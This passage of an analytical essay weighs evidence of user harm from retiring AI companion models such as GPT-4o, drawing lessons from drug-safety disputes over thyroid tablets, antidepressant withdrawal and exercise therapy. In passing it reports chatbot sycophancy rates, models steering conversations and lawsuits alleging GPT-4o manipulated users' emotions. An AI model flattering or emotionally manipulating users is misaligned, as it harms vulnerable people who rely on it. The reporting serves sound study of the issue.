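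OpenAI's 0.1% is the share of users who chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported it in Fortune as the share who still used the model every day, which is a different group. The share who chose GPT-4o at least once in a week could range from 0.1%, if the same people chose it every day, to 0.7%, if different people chose it each day. Campaigners also objected that the figure counts free users, who could not choose the model. If one user in 20 were a paying subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

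OpenAI has not published an estimate of how common emotional attachment was among GPT-4o users. The 1.2 million people who show attachment in a given week might include most GPT-4o users or very few. OpenAI could answer this by running the same classifier on GPT-4o conversations and publishing the result.

In OpenAI's October post, clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This supports OpenAI's claim that the newer model behaves better by the company's standards, but it doesn't show that users became less dependent. OpenAI trains the model to encourage relationships with other people, and a user who wants a companion may find that cold.

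Anthropic's figures likewise describe what Claude does. When people sought personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations, and in 25% when the subject was relationships. Anthropic then trained a newer model that was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in a stress test on relationship guidance. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked, and it suggests interviewing people afterwards.

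### What the logs miss

The people who suffer most from a change may be the first to leave. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 users are in distress when a company removes it, and 30 of them cancel along with 50 others. Only 20 of the remaining 920 users are in distress, so the rate falls from 5% to about 2% even though nobody feels better. A company can avoid this error by keeping everyone who used the old model in the count. One #keep4o post that Lai collected reads, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." If the poster did switch to Google's chatbot, OpenAI's logs would show only that they had stopped sending messages.

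Users who confided in GPT-4o and stayed after it was replaced may be unwilling to confide in the new model. They might post about their distress on X instead, or tell no one. The logs would then show less distress after the change, even though users felt more.

A new model can also change the labels without changing how anyone feels. Some of OpenAI's classifiers label ChatGPT's own messages, and Phang and colleagues warn that an engaging model may express affection whatever the user does. If an update stops ChatGPT from using pet names, the label for them will immediately become rarer.

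Users' messages also change, because people respond to what the model asks. For example, a model that often asks how someone feels will get more messages about feelings. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 300 people. The share of conversations in which a person followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period, and ChatGPT's steering of conversations became much more noticeable after GPT-4o's release.

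A lab can reduce this problem by applying an unchanged classifier to the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the model replies. It should also have people check samples from before and after the switch, in case the classifier makes more mistakes with one style of conversation. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with past ones, because it keeps refining its definitions and methods.

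Even if a classifier is consistent, its results can change because different people are using the product or giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new Claude models that month, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them, partly because different people may have been giving feedback.

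### The company's interest, privacy and outside access

A company that studies its own logs has a stake in what it finds. OpenAI reports that a court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. Evidence that GPT-4o made people dependent would support the decision to retire it, but it could also help people suing the company. Evidence that the retirement hurt people would help the campaign to reverse it. OpenAI may therefore have reason not to look closely at either question, although it has published unflattering findings before, including its account of the April update. Giving outside researchers the final say, as Meta did in the Facebook and Instagram trials, would make OpenAI's results more credible.

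A company can't simply hand over its users' conversations. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls*, a 2026 study that doesn't concern persona changes, explains that emotional messages are sensitive because they can reveal a person's mental state and vulnerabilities, and that users underrate this risk compared with the risk to their financial data. Even a list of accounts labelled "suicidal" could do serious damage if it leaked.

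Privacy protections also limit what researchers can learn. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person through a model change. Phang and colleagues linked labels to user accounts but didn't store the conversations for the study, which makes it harder to check the labels later.

Users can give researchers their own records instead. Karnam and colleagues asked people to use their right of access under the EU's data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, and paid them $5 to donate the conversations. They collected 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, each with its date and the model used. People had written most of these messages without knowing that researchers would read them, so the study had little effect on what they said.

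Donated records are promising for studying persona changes because researchers can see when the model changed and ask the donors how they were doing. But a random sample of 300 ChatGPT users would probably include nobody who was still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026. Researchers would have to recruit through places like r/chatgptcomplaints, which would reintroduce self-selection, though the donated records would not depend on memory.

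*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses a larger collection, 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The conversations run up to February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so they can show little of what happened afterwards. An automated system replaced details such as names and locations with generic labels.

Many people are unwilling to donate their conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) draws on a survey of 303 Replika and Character.AI users, of whom 167 agreed to share their conversations and 130 provided more than screenshots. Users with the most intimate conversations may have been the most likely to refuse.

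Researchers can also seek out people who say they were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of 19 such people. Journalists had confirmed some of the events described in the logs. The study excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it can show how delusional conversations develop but not how common they are.

A regulator or court with the power to demand records could obtain totals for all users, including those who left, which donors can't provide. It could ask OpenAI what share of frequent GPT-4o users stopped using ChatGPT within a month of 13 February 2026, and compare that with the share among equally frequent users of other models. It could also demand the error rates of the classifiers behind the company's published estimates. OpenAI could supply these figures without sharing any transcripts.

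## What medicine learned from patient-collected reports

Drug regulators have long dealt with patients who say a treatment harmed them, and they can demand the kind of records that researchers can't get from OpenAI. In some of these disputes, patients gathered evidence first and better data came later, so we can see how far off the patients were and in which direction.

### How regulators use reports

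Doctors, pharmacists and, in many countries, patients can tell a national monitoring centre when they suspect a side effect. Regulators call these spontaneous reports, because nobody asked for them. They don't use them to estimate how common a side effect is, because most side effects go unreported. *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* (Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues, 2025) cites a chiropractic trial in which researchers found 88 times as many adverse events by asking about them as by waiting for people to mention them. For the same reason, the fact that nobody used the "Report Harm" button in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial is weak evidence of safety.

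Publicity increases the number of reports. Britain's reporting scheme received 3,226 reports about levothyroxine, the standard thyroid hormone tablet, between 1967 and 2024, according to *Risk of Death and Adverse Effects in Patients on Liothyronine*. In France, almost ten times as many people reported problems with one brand in 13 months.

Regulators use the reports to find signals, meaning patterns that justify an investigation. One common method compares a drug's reports with those about other drugs:

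reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention a symptom / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 20 of 200 reports about a drug mention eye pain, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the rates are 10% and 1%, a ratio of 10. A typical rule flags a symptom when the ratio is at least 2 and at least three people have reported it. If publicity increases reports of all the drug's symptoms by the same factor, the ratio stays the same, but it rises if news stories mention eye pain in particular.

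A large number of reports about one drug can also hide problems with others. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* describes how patients sent many reports about the French thyroid tablets in 2017. These made up 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports reviewed in Nice. A symptom common in those reports would not have stood out in reports about any other drug unless analysts excluded the thyroid tablets from the comparison.

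### New Zealand's thyroid tablets

About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking thyroid hormone in 2007, and the government funded only one brand, Eltroxin. That year GlaxoSmithKline changed the tablet's inactive ingredients, size and colour but not the hormone. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to *The Nocebo Effect*. Independent tests found that the new tablets contained the right amount of hormone and that people absorbed as much from them, on average, as from the old ones.

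Publicity explains much of the increase. Three regions where local newspapers covered the story heavily had 22% of the population but 41% of the reports. Auckland, where the media covered it less, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports. People in the three regions were therefore about 3.6 times as likely to report a problem as people in Auckland. Reports fell from 492 in September 2008 to 21 in November, after the authorities announced that they were approving another brand.

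But the reports began before the publicity. Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change* (2008), by M. Tatley, director of the national monitoring centre, counts 663 reports by the end of August 2008. Of these, 622 arrived after the media coverage in mid-June. The other 41 arrived in the eight months before it, which was already about three times as many as in the previous three decades. About half the reports came from family doctors and pharmacists. Some patients had blood tests showing too little thyroid hormone, and some recovered after small increases in dose, which suggests they absorbed less from the new tablet. Tatley could not explain the eye pain and headaches, but concluded that "a real issue is apparent".

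The company made a similar change in Israel in 2011. Clinicians there began hearing about underactive and overactive thyroids before they knew the tablets had changed, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. Their patients may have noticed the tablets were different, but news stories can't have prompted those first complaints.

### Harm from expecting harm

The nocebo effect is harm caused by expecting harm. Someone who reads that a new tablet causes headaches may lie awake worrying about it and have a headache the next day. In misattribution, a person blames the tablet for a headache they would have had anyway. Both probably contributed to the reports from New Zealand, and a monitoring centre can rarely tell them apart.

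A headache caused by worry about a new tablet hurts as much as one caused by a chemical in it. Switching tablets still caused the headache, since the person would not have worried otherwise. In the terms used earlier for chatbots, this nocebo headache is part of the effect of the change on current users, but not part of the effect of taking the new tablet rather than the old one. A headache that would have happened anyway, but is blamed on the new tablet, is part of neither effect.

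Researchers can test for a nocebo effect by giving people the old and new tablets in identical capsules. If complaints are equally common with both, the new tablet isn't causing them. The company then has little reason to change the recipe, but it still has good reason to warn patients properly and offer them an alternative.

### France and the limits of an average

In March 2017 Merck replaced the lactose in Levothyrox, then the only levothyroxine product in France, with mannitol and citric acid to keep the dose more stable. By April 2018, 31,411 people had reported side effects, about 1.4% of those who had been switched. *Risks of reformulation* (Casassus, 2018) reports that a petition to bring back the old tablet had 318,077 signatures by February 2018. That is about ten times the number of people who reported side effects, so treating signatures as a count of patients would be a mistake.

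Merck had tested the tablets on healthy volunteers, each of whom took both versions. Regulators look at the ratio of the amount of hormone that reaches the blood from the new tablet to the amount from the old one. The 90% confidence interval for the average ratio has to lie between 0.90 and 1.11, and it did. But if half the patients absorbed 10% more from the new tablet and half absorbed 10% less, the average ratio would still be close to 1.

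Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, calculated the ratio for each of 204 volunteers. When they subtracted the hormone already in each volunteer's blood before the dose, as European rules require, only 33% of the ratios were between 0.90 and 1.11. Without that subtraction, 83% were. They argue that the 83% figure may be too reassuring, because a healthy thyroid can make up for a weaker tablet and a patient's often can't.

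Ordinary variation could explain most of the two-thirds of people who fell outside the range, so the 33% doesn't show that the others got a different dose from the new tablet. People absorb different amounts on different days, and the calculation compares one dose of each tablet. Concordet and colleagues cite nine earlier trials of levothyroxine in which the same person's absorption varied by 9.3% on average, and by 15.5% in the most variable trial. If absorption varies by w from dose to dose, the ratio of two doses varies by about √2 × w. At 9.3%, about 42% of people would fall outside the range even if they took the same tablet twice, and at 15.5% about 63% would.

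Merck's side also objected that subtracting the baseline adds noise. In *Authors’ Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), Concordet and colleagues answered that their figure was only a "warning signal" and that a trial giving each volunteer each tablet more than once could separate noise from real differences. *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al* (2019) added that they had made no claim about the symptoms patients reported. They had shown that Merck's trial couldn't rule out a problem for some patients, but they hadn't shown that a problem existed.

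Blood tests were also inconclusive. Of 1,745 people who reported side effects and had thyroid tests from before and after the switch, 23% had too little thyroid hormone and 10% had too much. Nobody can tell whether these rates are unusual without the same figures for people who had no complaints.

Health records gave clearer evidence about serious illness. EPI-PHARE's *Impact of Levothyrox formulation change on health and healthcare use in France* (2019) compared about a million people who started the new tablet in spring 2017 with as many similar people who had taken the old one a year earlier. Deaths were about equally common in both groups, and hospital stays were slightly less common with the new tablet. Visits to doctors rose by 2%, from 6.08 to 6.20 per person. Even such a small average increase could mean that 3% of patients each made four extra visits.

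The extra visits came between August and October 2017, regardless of when people had started the new tablet, according to *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2019), a summary by the French drug regulator, ANSM. If the tablet alone had caused the visits, their timing should have depended on when each person started taking it. Something that affected everyone at once, such as publicity, is a better explanation. Use of tranquillisers also rose, and 18% of the patients had moved to another product by the end of the year. ANSM found no sign that the new tablet was toxic but accepted that some patients had difficulty with the change.

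The courts focused on how Merck had told patients. In March 2022 the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 255 FS-B* (2022) upheld a finding of fault, because the only notice of the new ingredients was in dense small print when the company could have put a clear message on the box. Merck had to pay €1,000 each to 3,329 people for moral harm, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. ANSM has itself been under formal investigation since December 2024 over how it informed patients, and denies any deception in ANSM's *Communiqué Levothyrox* (2025). The old formula will stay on sale until the end of 2028, according to Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Lévothyrox : l’ancienne formulation disponible jusqu’en 2028 !*

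### Judging a single case

Population records say little about whether a tablet harmed one particular person. For that, doctors often use a scoring system such as the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions. These are the most relevant ones:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the problem start after the person took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when they stopped? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it come back when they took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
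| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it also appear when they took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Does objective evidence, such as a blood test, confirm it? | +1 | 0 |

An unknown answer scores 0. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the problem, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means it is doubtful that it did. In *A rare case report of delayed thyroxine hypersensitivity*, Hana and Saharuddin (2025) used the scale to support their diagnosis of a woman who developed rashes and swelling after three months on thyroxine and reacted again to another preparation.

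In New Zealand, 92 reports described people who got better after stopping the new Eltroxin, and 30 described symptoms that returned when people took it again. Someone with both experiences scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 from the first three questions, which is enough for "probable". But these patients knew which tablet they were taking, so a nocebo reaction could have produced the same score. The placebo question would help, but hardly anyone outside a trial can answer it. The scale is better at showing that the switch caused a symptom than at showing whether the cause was the tablet's chemistry or the patient's worry about it.

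### Coming off antidepressants

People who stop taking antidepressants can become dizzy, nauseous, anxious or unable to sleep. Doctors generally thought these symptoms were mild and brief until 2019, when James Davies and John Read published a review that drew partly on online surveys. They estimated that 56% of people who stop have symptoms, and that nearly half of those people call them severe. Some treatment guidelines changed as a result.

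In 2024 Jonathan Henssler and colleagues published a much lower estimate, based mostly on trials. Moncrieff and colleagues, including Davies and Read, then reanalysed some of Henssler's data and again arrived at a high figure. Henssler and his co-authors Baethge and Bschor defended the original estimate in *Double counting, double standards* (2025).

| Estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Any symptom after stopping an antidepressant (Henssler) | 31% |
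| Any symptom after stopping a placebo (Henssler) | 17% |
| Difference between drug and placebo within the same trials (Henssler) | 8 points |
| Severe symptoms after stopping an antidepressant (Henssler) | 3% |
| Any symptom, in five studies that asked about withdrawal systematically, with no placebo subtracted (Moncrieff) | 55% |

The people who stopped taking a placebo had no drug to withdraw from. Some had ordinary headaches or bad nights, and others probably felt worse because they expected to. An online survey counts all these symptoms as withdrawal. But the trials could miss real withdrawal. In 52 of Henssler's 62 groups of patients, the figures didn't come from a dedicated withdrawal questionnaire, and in most of the 52 for which details were available, patients had to bring up the symptoms themselves. Researchers may also have mistaken withdrawal for returning depression.

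Systematic questions can also pick up symptoms that a drug didn't cause. Baethge and colleagues point to a trial in which 44% of people reported symptoms on a standard withdrawal checklist after stopping a placebo. Without a similar placebo comparison, we can't tell from Moncrieff's 55% how much withdrawal the drugs cause. That estimate also comes from only 601 people, and its interval runs from 31% to 81%.

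The severity of symptoms may be more informative than whether any occur. Moncrieff and colleagues read Henssler's data as showing that symptoms in general were about twice as common after stopping a drug as after stopping a placebo, but that signs of severe withdrawal were almost five times as common. They note that these signs were crude, such as leaving the trial. Still, mild symptoms are common in everyone, so counting them makes a real difference harder to see.

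The two sides also disagree about whether the trials studied the right people. Participants had taken antidepressants for less than six months on average, while half of British users have taken them for more than a year. Baethge and colleagues reply that three meta-analyses found no statistically significant link between length of treatment and withdrawal. That is weak reassurance, because most people had taken the drug for a year or more in only nine of the groups in Henssler's analysis. The chatbot trials with newcomers also lack long-term users.

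A recent study with a comparison group could support either side. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 50% of people who stopped their antidepressant had at least four symptoms, compared with 21% of those who had not, a difference of 29 percentage points (interval 8 to 72).

*Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* reports withdrawal rates of about 55% in surveys and unblinded studies, and about 30% in double-blind studies. The odds are nearly three times as high in the first group, which roughly indicates how much selection and expectation together can inflate a result. But even at 30%, withdrawal is common enough for doctors to warn patients about it. Few studies have tested the most serious complaint, that withdrawal can last for months or years. Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping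 antidepressants*, found only seven with usable data on symptoms lasting six weeks or more.

### Exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome

People with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME/CFS, typically get worse after exertion. In graded exercise therapy, they increase their activity in planned steps. The best-known trial, PACE, randomly assigned 641 patients to graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), pacing (staying within one's limits) or specialist medical care. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2021 National Institute for Health* summarises the trial's finding that graded exercise and CBT reduced fatigue and improved physical functioning more than the other two.

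Patients' surveys suggested the opposite. *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*, a paper by opponents of the therapy, describes a survey of 2,274 patients in which 81% reported that graded exercise had made their symptoms worse. In pooled earlier surveys, at least half reported the same. But when researchers followed up people treated with CBT and graded exercise at National Health Service clinics, about 31% were worse after two to five years, including 13.5% who were only "a little worse". Following up patients from a clinic's list probably gives a fairer picture than circulating a survey among patient groups. Even the 31% doesn't show that the therapy caused the decline, since some people would have got worse without it.

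The trials had comparison groups but recorded harm poorly. Peter White, who led PACE, and a colleague pooled ten trials and found that patients given graded exercise were no more likely to drop out or rate their health as worse than those in comparison groups. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, another critical paper, points out that White and his colleague didn't count people who were "a little worse" as having deteriorated. The trials' evidence of benefit also relied heavily on ratings by patients who knew which therapy they were getting, and expectation can make a treatment look better as easily as worse. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* notes that PACE found no improvement in fitness on a step test and no reduction in time lost from work.

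NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, recommended graded exercise in 2007 and withdrew that recommendation in 2021. According to *What Primary Care Practitioners Need to Know about the New NICE Guideline*, its reviewers rated the trial evidence as low or very low quality and thought bias could explain the modest benefits. Interviews and other qualitative evidence, also of low quality, consistently included reports of harm to some patients, and these reports matched committee members' own experience as clinicians and patients.

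Signe Flottorp and other critics objected that NICE had preferred "anecdotal evidence from patient group surveys and qualitative studies" to safety data from trials. *The Updated NICE Guidance Exposed the Serious Flaws in CBT* quotes this objection and replies that a Cochrane review co-written by one of the critics had called the effect on serious harms uncertain because most trials didn't report them. The surveys can't show that graded exercise harms most patients, and the trials recorded harm too poorly to show that it is safe. Because NICE also doubted the treatment's benefits, it could stop recommending it without knowing how common the harm was. If the benefits had been large and certain, the same reports of harm would have been a weaker reason to withdraw it.

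### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

In both the Levothyrox switch and the removal of GPT-4o, a company imposed a change on everyone at once, and evidence about the average user can't show how the most affected people fared. Withdrawal can also be confused with relapse here, as it can in medicine. If someone becomes depressed after losing an AI companion, the loss may be the cause, or the depression that led them to the companion may have returned.

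But the hormone in the thyroid tablets stayed the same, which gave regulators good reason to doubt that the new tablets were toxic. A lab that replaces a model has changed the thing users complain about, so it can't assume that most complaints are nocebo effects just because most complaints about the thyroid tablets may have been. Also, no blood test can confirm that a user has lost something they needed.

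Labs should also treat expectation differently from how drug researchers do. Researchers who want to find out what a tablet does are right to subtract the effects of patients knowing they were switched, but for someone who has lost a chatbot, knowing about the change is part of the transition harm.

Doctors and pharmacists filed about half the Eltroxin reports received by New Zealand's monitoring centre. Chatbot users have no equivalent centre, so a doctor whose patient deteriorates after a model is retired has no obvious place to report it.

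Unlike drug companies, labs can bring back an old version without reopening a production line. A lab could therefore run a blind comparison of two models in which users try the same model more than once, the kind of repetition Concordet and colleagues wanted for Levothyrox. It could then check whether users' ratings differ more between the models than between two sessions with the same model.

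## How a lab can weigh conflicting evidence when it decides

When complaints arrive about a newly announced model retirement, the lab rarely has a blind comparison ready. In the first week it has posts, its own logs, and perhaps a survey run by users. Better evidence takes longer to produce, and some of it can come only from the lab.

| Source | What it can estimate | Main bias | Smallest effect or rarest harm it can detect | Speed | Who controls the data |
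|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own survey | Remembered benefit; kinds of harm | Who answers; memory | Can turn up very rare harms, but not their rate | Days to weeks | The campaign |
| Posts and testimonies | Whether anyone was harmed, and how | Who posts, and why | A single case, but no rate | Hours | Users and platforms |
| Trial with newcomers | Persona effect over some weeks | Leaves out attached users | About 0.1 sd; severe harms above roughly 1 in 300 | Months | Researchers |
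| Staggered removal | Effect of the change on current users | Each group knows what the others have | 0.1 sd with 1,600 people per group; a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 with 23,500 | One to three months | The company |
| Panel with daily prompts | How distress develops and fades | Who enrols and who drops out | 0.1 sd with about 920 people per group, if chance decides who loses the model first | Two to three months, starting before the announcement | The company or researchers |
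| Usage telemetry | What all users do | The same behaviour can mean better or worse wellbeing | Tiny changes in use; false alarms swamp rare distress | Immediate | The company |

The evidence that arrives fastest is the worst for estimating how common a harm is. If a lab waits for users to protest a model change before it plans a study, it will be too late to collect baseline data from before the change.

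### Which findings about GPT-4o really conflict

People in the community survey recalled GPT-4o improving their lives by three or four points out of ten. In the British trial, average emotional health was the same with warm chatbots as with cold ones. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. These figures measure different things, though campaigners and critics cite them against each other. The survey compares life with GPT-4o to life before it, the trial compares two personas among people who mostly had no attachment to either, and the 0.1% counts how many people used the model.

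All three could be accurate. Suppose GPT-4o transformed the lives of 5% of its 800,000 users and did nothing for the rest. That is 40,000 people, or one in 20,000 ChatGPT users. A trial that picked 2,026 ChatGPT users at random would have a 90% chance of including none of them, while a survey posted under a protest hashtag could easily reach several hundred of them.

The evidence still conflicts on two points, one of which is human contact. In the survey, 75% of users said their human connections improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o, according to the #Keep4o Community's case file. But participants in the trial that paid people to give up AI for two weeks reported more social contact without it. Both results are about having a chatbot versus not having one.

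Differences between the two groups may explain this, and so may the length of the trial. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) warns that taking something away for a short time doesn't reveal the effects of using it for years. In its example, long-time users of the language app Duolingo who stop for a week keep nearly all their fluency, which doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Similarly, if GPT-4o gave someone the confidence to make friends, two weeks without it would not undo that.

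The same argument also weakens the campaign's case. Smokers who quit are irritable and gain weight for weeks, so a two-week trial of quitting would make smoking look good for people. A user's distress after losing GPT-4o is likewise poor evidence that the model was good for that user.

The other disagreement is about whether newer models adequately replace GPT-4o. OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that improvements to personality and creative work were "now in place" in newer models. Nearly all the survey respondents who had looked for a substitute said they hadn't found one. Both claims address the same question, but neither side has good evidence. The survey left out people who had happily moved on, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any test of whether people who preferred GPT-4o were content with its successors.

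### State the decision, then discount each source

Whether to retire a model is too broad a question for evidence to answer. A lab considering three more months of access needs to know how much harm the delay would prevent. If it is considering permanent access, it needs to know the persona effect over years. To set a budget for support, it needs to know how many people are seriously affected.

The lab can then ask how well each source answers that question. Medical guideline panels do this with GRADE, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. Panels lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or indirectness, meaning the people or treatments studied differ from those the decision is about. A study's rating can therefore change with the question. The British trial is fairly good evidence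 about how a month with a warm chatbot affects new users, but it is very indirect evidence about how people are affected by losing a companion of two years, and a GRADE panel would probably rate it low for that question.

GRADE also separates certainty in the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can sometimes strongly recommend a precaution on weak evidence, if the possible harm is grave and the precaution has few drawbacks.

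A lab that wants a number can borrow from bias-adjusted meta-analysis. An ordinary meta-analysis averages studies and gives more weight to those with smaller random error, which is disastrous if a large study is badly biased. In the adjusted version, assessors first estimate how far bias has probably moved each result, and how unsure they are about that:

adjusted result = reported result − expected bias

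weight = 1 / (random error² + uncertainty about the bias²)

Suppose that 645 volunteers report that their wellbeing fell by an average of 0.60 sd after a removal, with a random error of 0.04, and that 100 randomly chosen users show a fall of 0.15 sd, with an error of 0.10. An ordinary meta-analysis gives the volunteers 86% of the weight, for a combined estimate of 0.54 sd. Now suppose that the assessors think selection and memory inflated the volunteers' result by 0.35 sd, give or take 0.30, and that they expect no bias in the random sample, give or take 0.05. The volunteers' weight drops to 12%, and the combined estimate drops to 0.16 sd.

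The bias figures are judgments, and a lab that wants to dismiss a survey can always pick large ones, so outsiders should choose them before anyone sees the results. The lab should also give less weight to its own trials, because the groups in a staggered removal can affect each other. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a message about voting produced about 60,000 extra votes among those who saw it and 280,000 more among their friends. Grief and comfort may spread through a forum in a similar way.

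### How much likelier is the evidence if the harm is real?

Often the lab has no effect to average, only a campaign and some stories. It can still ask how much likelier it would be to see them if the harm were real than if it weren't. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a lab counts the harm from removing a model as "real" if the removal causes a new episode of depression in at least 1% of the model's daily users. Before any protest, the lab puts the probability that the harm is real at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9.

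Then a campaign starts. If the harm were real, the lab would expect a campaign nine times out of ten. But people also protest when they are merely annoyed. Users complained in November 2026 when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6, as reported by Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, and a post on Google's developer forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, makes the #keep4o case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the lab guesses that half of all harmless retirements would also set off a campaign. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and

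1/9 × 1.8 = 0.2

Odds of 0.2 are a probability of 0.2/1.2, or 17%. The campaign should worry the lab more than before, but not much more.

Next, some users hand over dated records, such as therapists' notes and prescriptions, showing that they got worse after the model disappeared. The lab judges such records five times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't. The odds become 0.2 × 5 = 1, a probability of 50%.

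The ratio of 5 depends heavily on how people found the records. If 5% of adults start an episode of depression each year, about 3,300 of 800,000 users would do so in the month after a removal, even if the removal affected nobody. A campaign that reached most of them could collect twenty truthful, well-documented cases by coincidence, which would barely change the odds. A ratio like 5 is reasonable if someone drew the cases at random from a larger pool, or if symptoms followed each removal and lifted when the model came back.

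The starting probability also matters. The same evidence raises a starting probability of 2% to 16%, and one of 30% to 79%. People who start that far apart will still disagree, but the lab can see whether the disagreement comes from how they read the new evidence or from what they believed beforehand. The lab should write down its own starting probability before the announcement, when nobody is angry yet.

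### Why repeated posts add so little

If the lab counted ten posts from the campaign as ten separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.8, it would multiply the odds by 357 and raise its probability from 10% to 98%. That would be a mistake because the posts aren't independent. Once a campaign exists, it will produce more posts whether or not anyone is depressed, so the second post has a ratio close to 1.

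Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, almost ten each. Counting accounts instead of posts removes the most obvious repetition, but people in a campaign also read the same threads and repeat the same statistics. If any two accounts' reports correlate at r for such reasons, n accounts carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 6,270 accounts and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the effective number of independent accounts is 10. This number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so another ten thousand accounts would still leave it at 10. The posts in Wu's collection all carried the same hashtag, so the fact that they were in 38 languages doesn't show that they were independent.

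The campaign's case file lists the 61,846 posts, the 645 survey respondents and more than 1,300 testimonies as separate foundations, but the same person could appear in all three. The main petition is even weaker evidence. According to 量子位, it opened in April 2025, months before anyone lost GPT-4o, and nobody disputes what a signature shows, which is that someone wanted to keep the model.

Evidence is stronger when it comes from people the campaign hasn't reached. If a few psychiatrists who had never heard of #keep4o noticed the same effects in their patients, their observations would be stronger evidence than thousands more posts.

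### Matching the action to the evidence

A probability of 17% or 50% doesn't tell the lab what to do. That depends on what it would cost to be wrong in each direction. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no serious harm, and B the net benefit of acting when there is. Acting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (B + C)

The ratios in this table are illustrations, and a lab would have to argue for its own.

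| Action | B compared with C | Act above | With the campaign alone (17%) | With the case records too (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 19 to 1 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Give longer notice and export tools | 7 to 1 | 12.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Restore the model for a few months | 2 to 1 | 33% | No | Yes |
| Keep it permanently | 1 to 3 | 75% | No | No |

Reports alone can therefore justify an inquiry, more notice, or help with the transition. An inquiry would be worthwhile even at the starting 10%, before anyone has complained. Drug safety regulators also investigate based on reports that they would never use to estimate a rate.

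A lab needs much more evidence to reverse a change permanently, partly because the reversal can do harm. GPT-4o missed more signs of crisis than its successors in Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that it manipulated users' emotions. The decision also depends on whether users would be better off with GPT-4o in five years, which their distress at its removal can't show.

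Under the campaign's proposed "Legacy Tier," users would pay extra for a frozen GPT-4o with a daily limit, so OpenAI would lose less money by keeping it. But OpenAI could not improve a frozen model's ability to detect when a user is in crisis.

Some actions need very little evidence to justify them. Storing a retired model's weights is cheap and lets the lab decide later what to do with them. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. The promise would be easy to justify even if retiring the model seemed very unlikely to harm users. Releasing the weights would need much stronger evidence, because nobody could take them back if the model turned out to be dangerous.

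A lab can agree to many of the campaign's demands without settling whether anyone was harmed. Among the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. About 12% asked for a fairer transition, and only 1% for compensation or similar redress. In *Request for transparency + model choice after removal of GPT-4o*, for example, one user asks for notice inside the app and documentation of how safety changes affect tone.

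The company pays to keep a model and users bear the harm of losing it, so the company has a reason to set C too high and B too low. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben of Cambridge and Nathan Matias of Cornell suggest in *Science* that panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set such thresholds for technology in general, deciding how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies.

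### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

In August 2025 OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within days, based on little more than complaints. Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez). OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Acting on such weak evidence was sensible because the company had been running the model the week before and could withdraw it again later.

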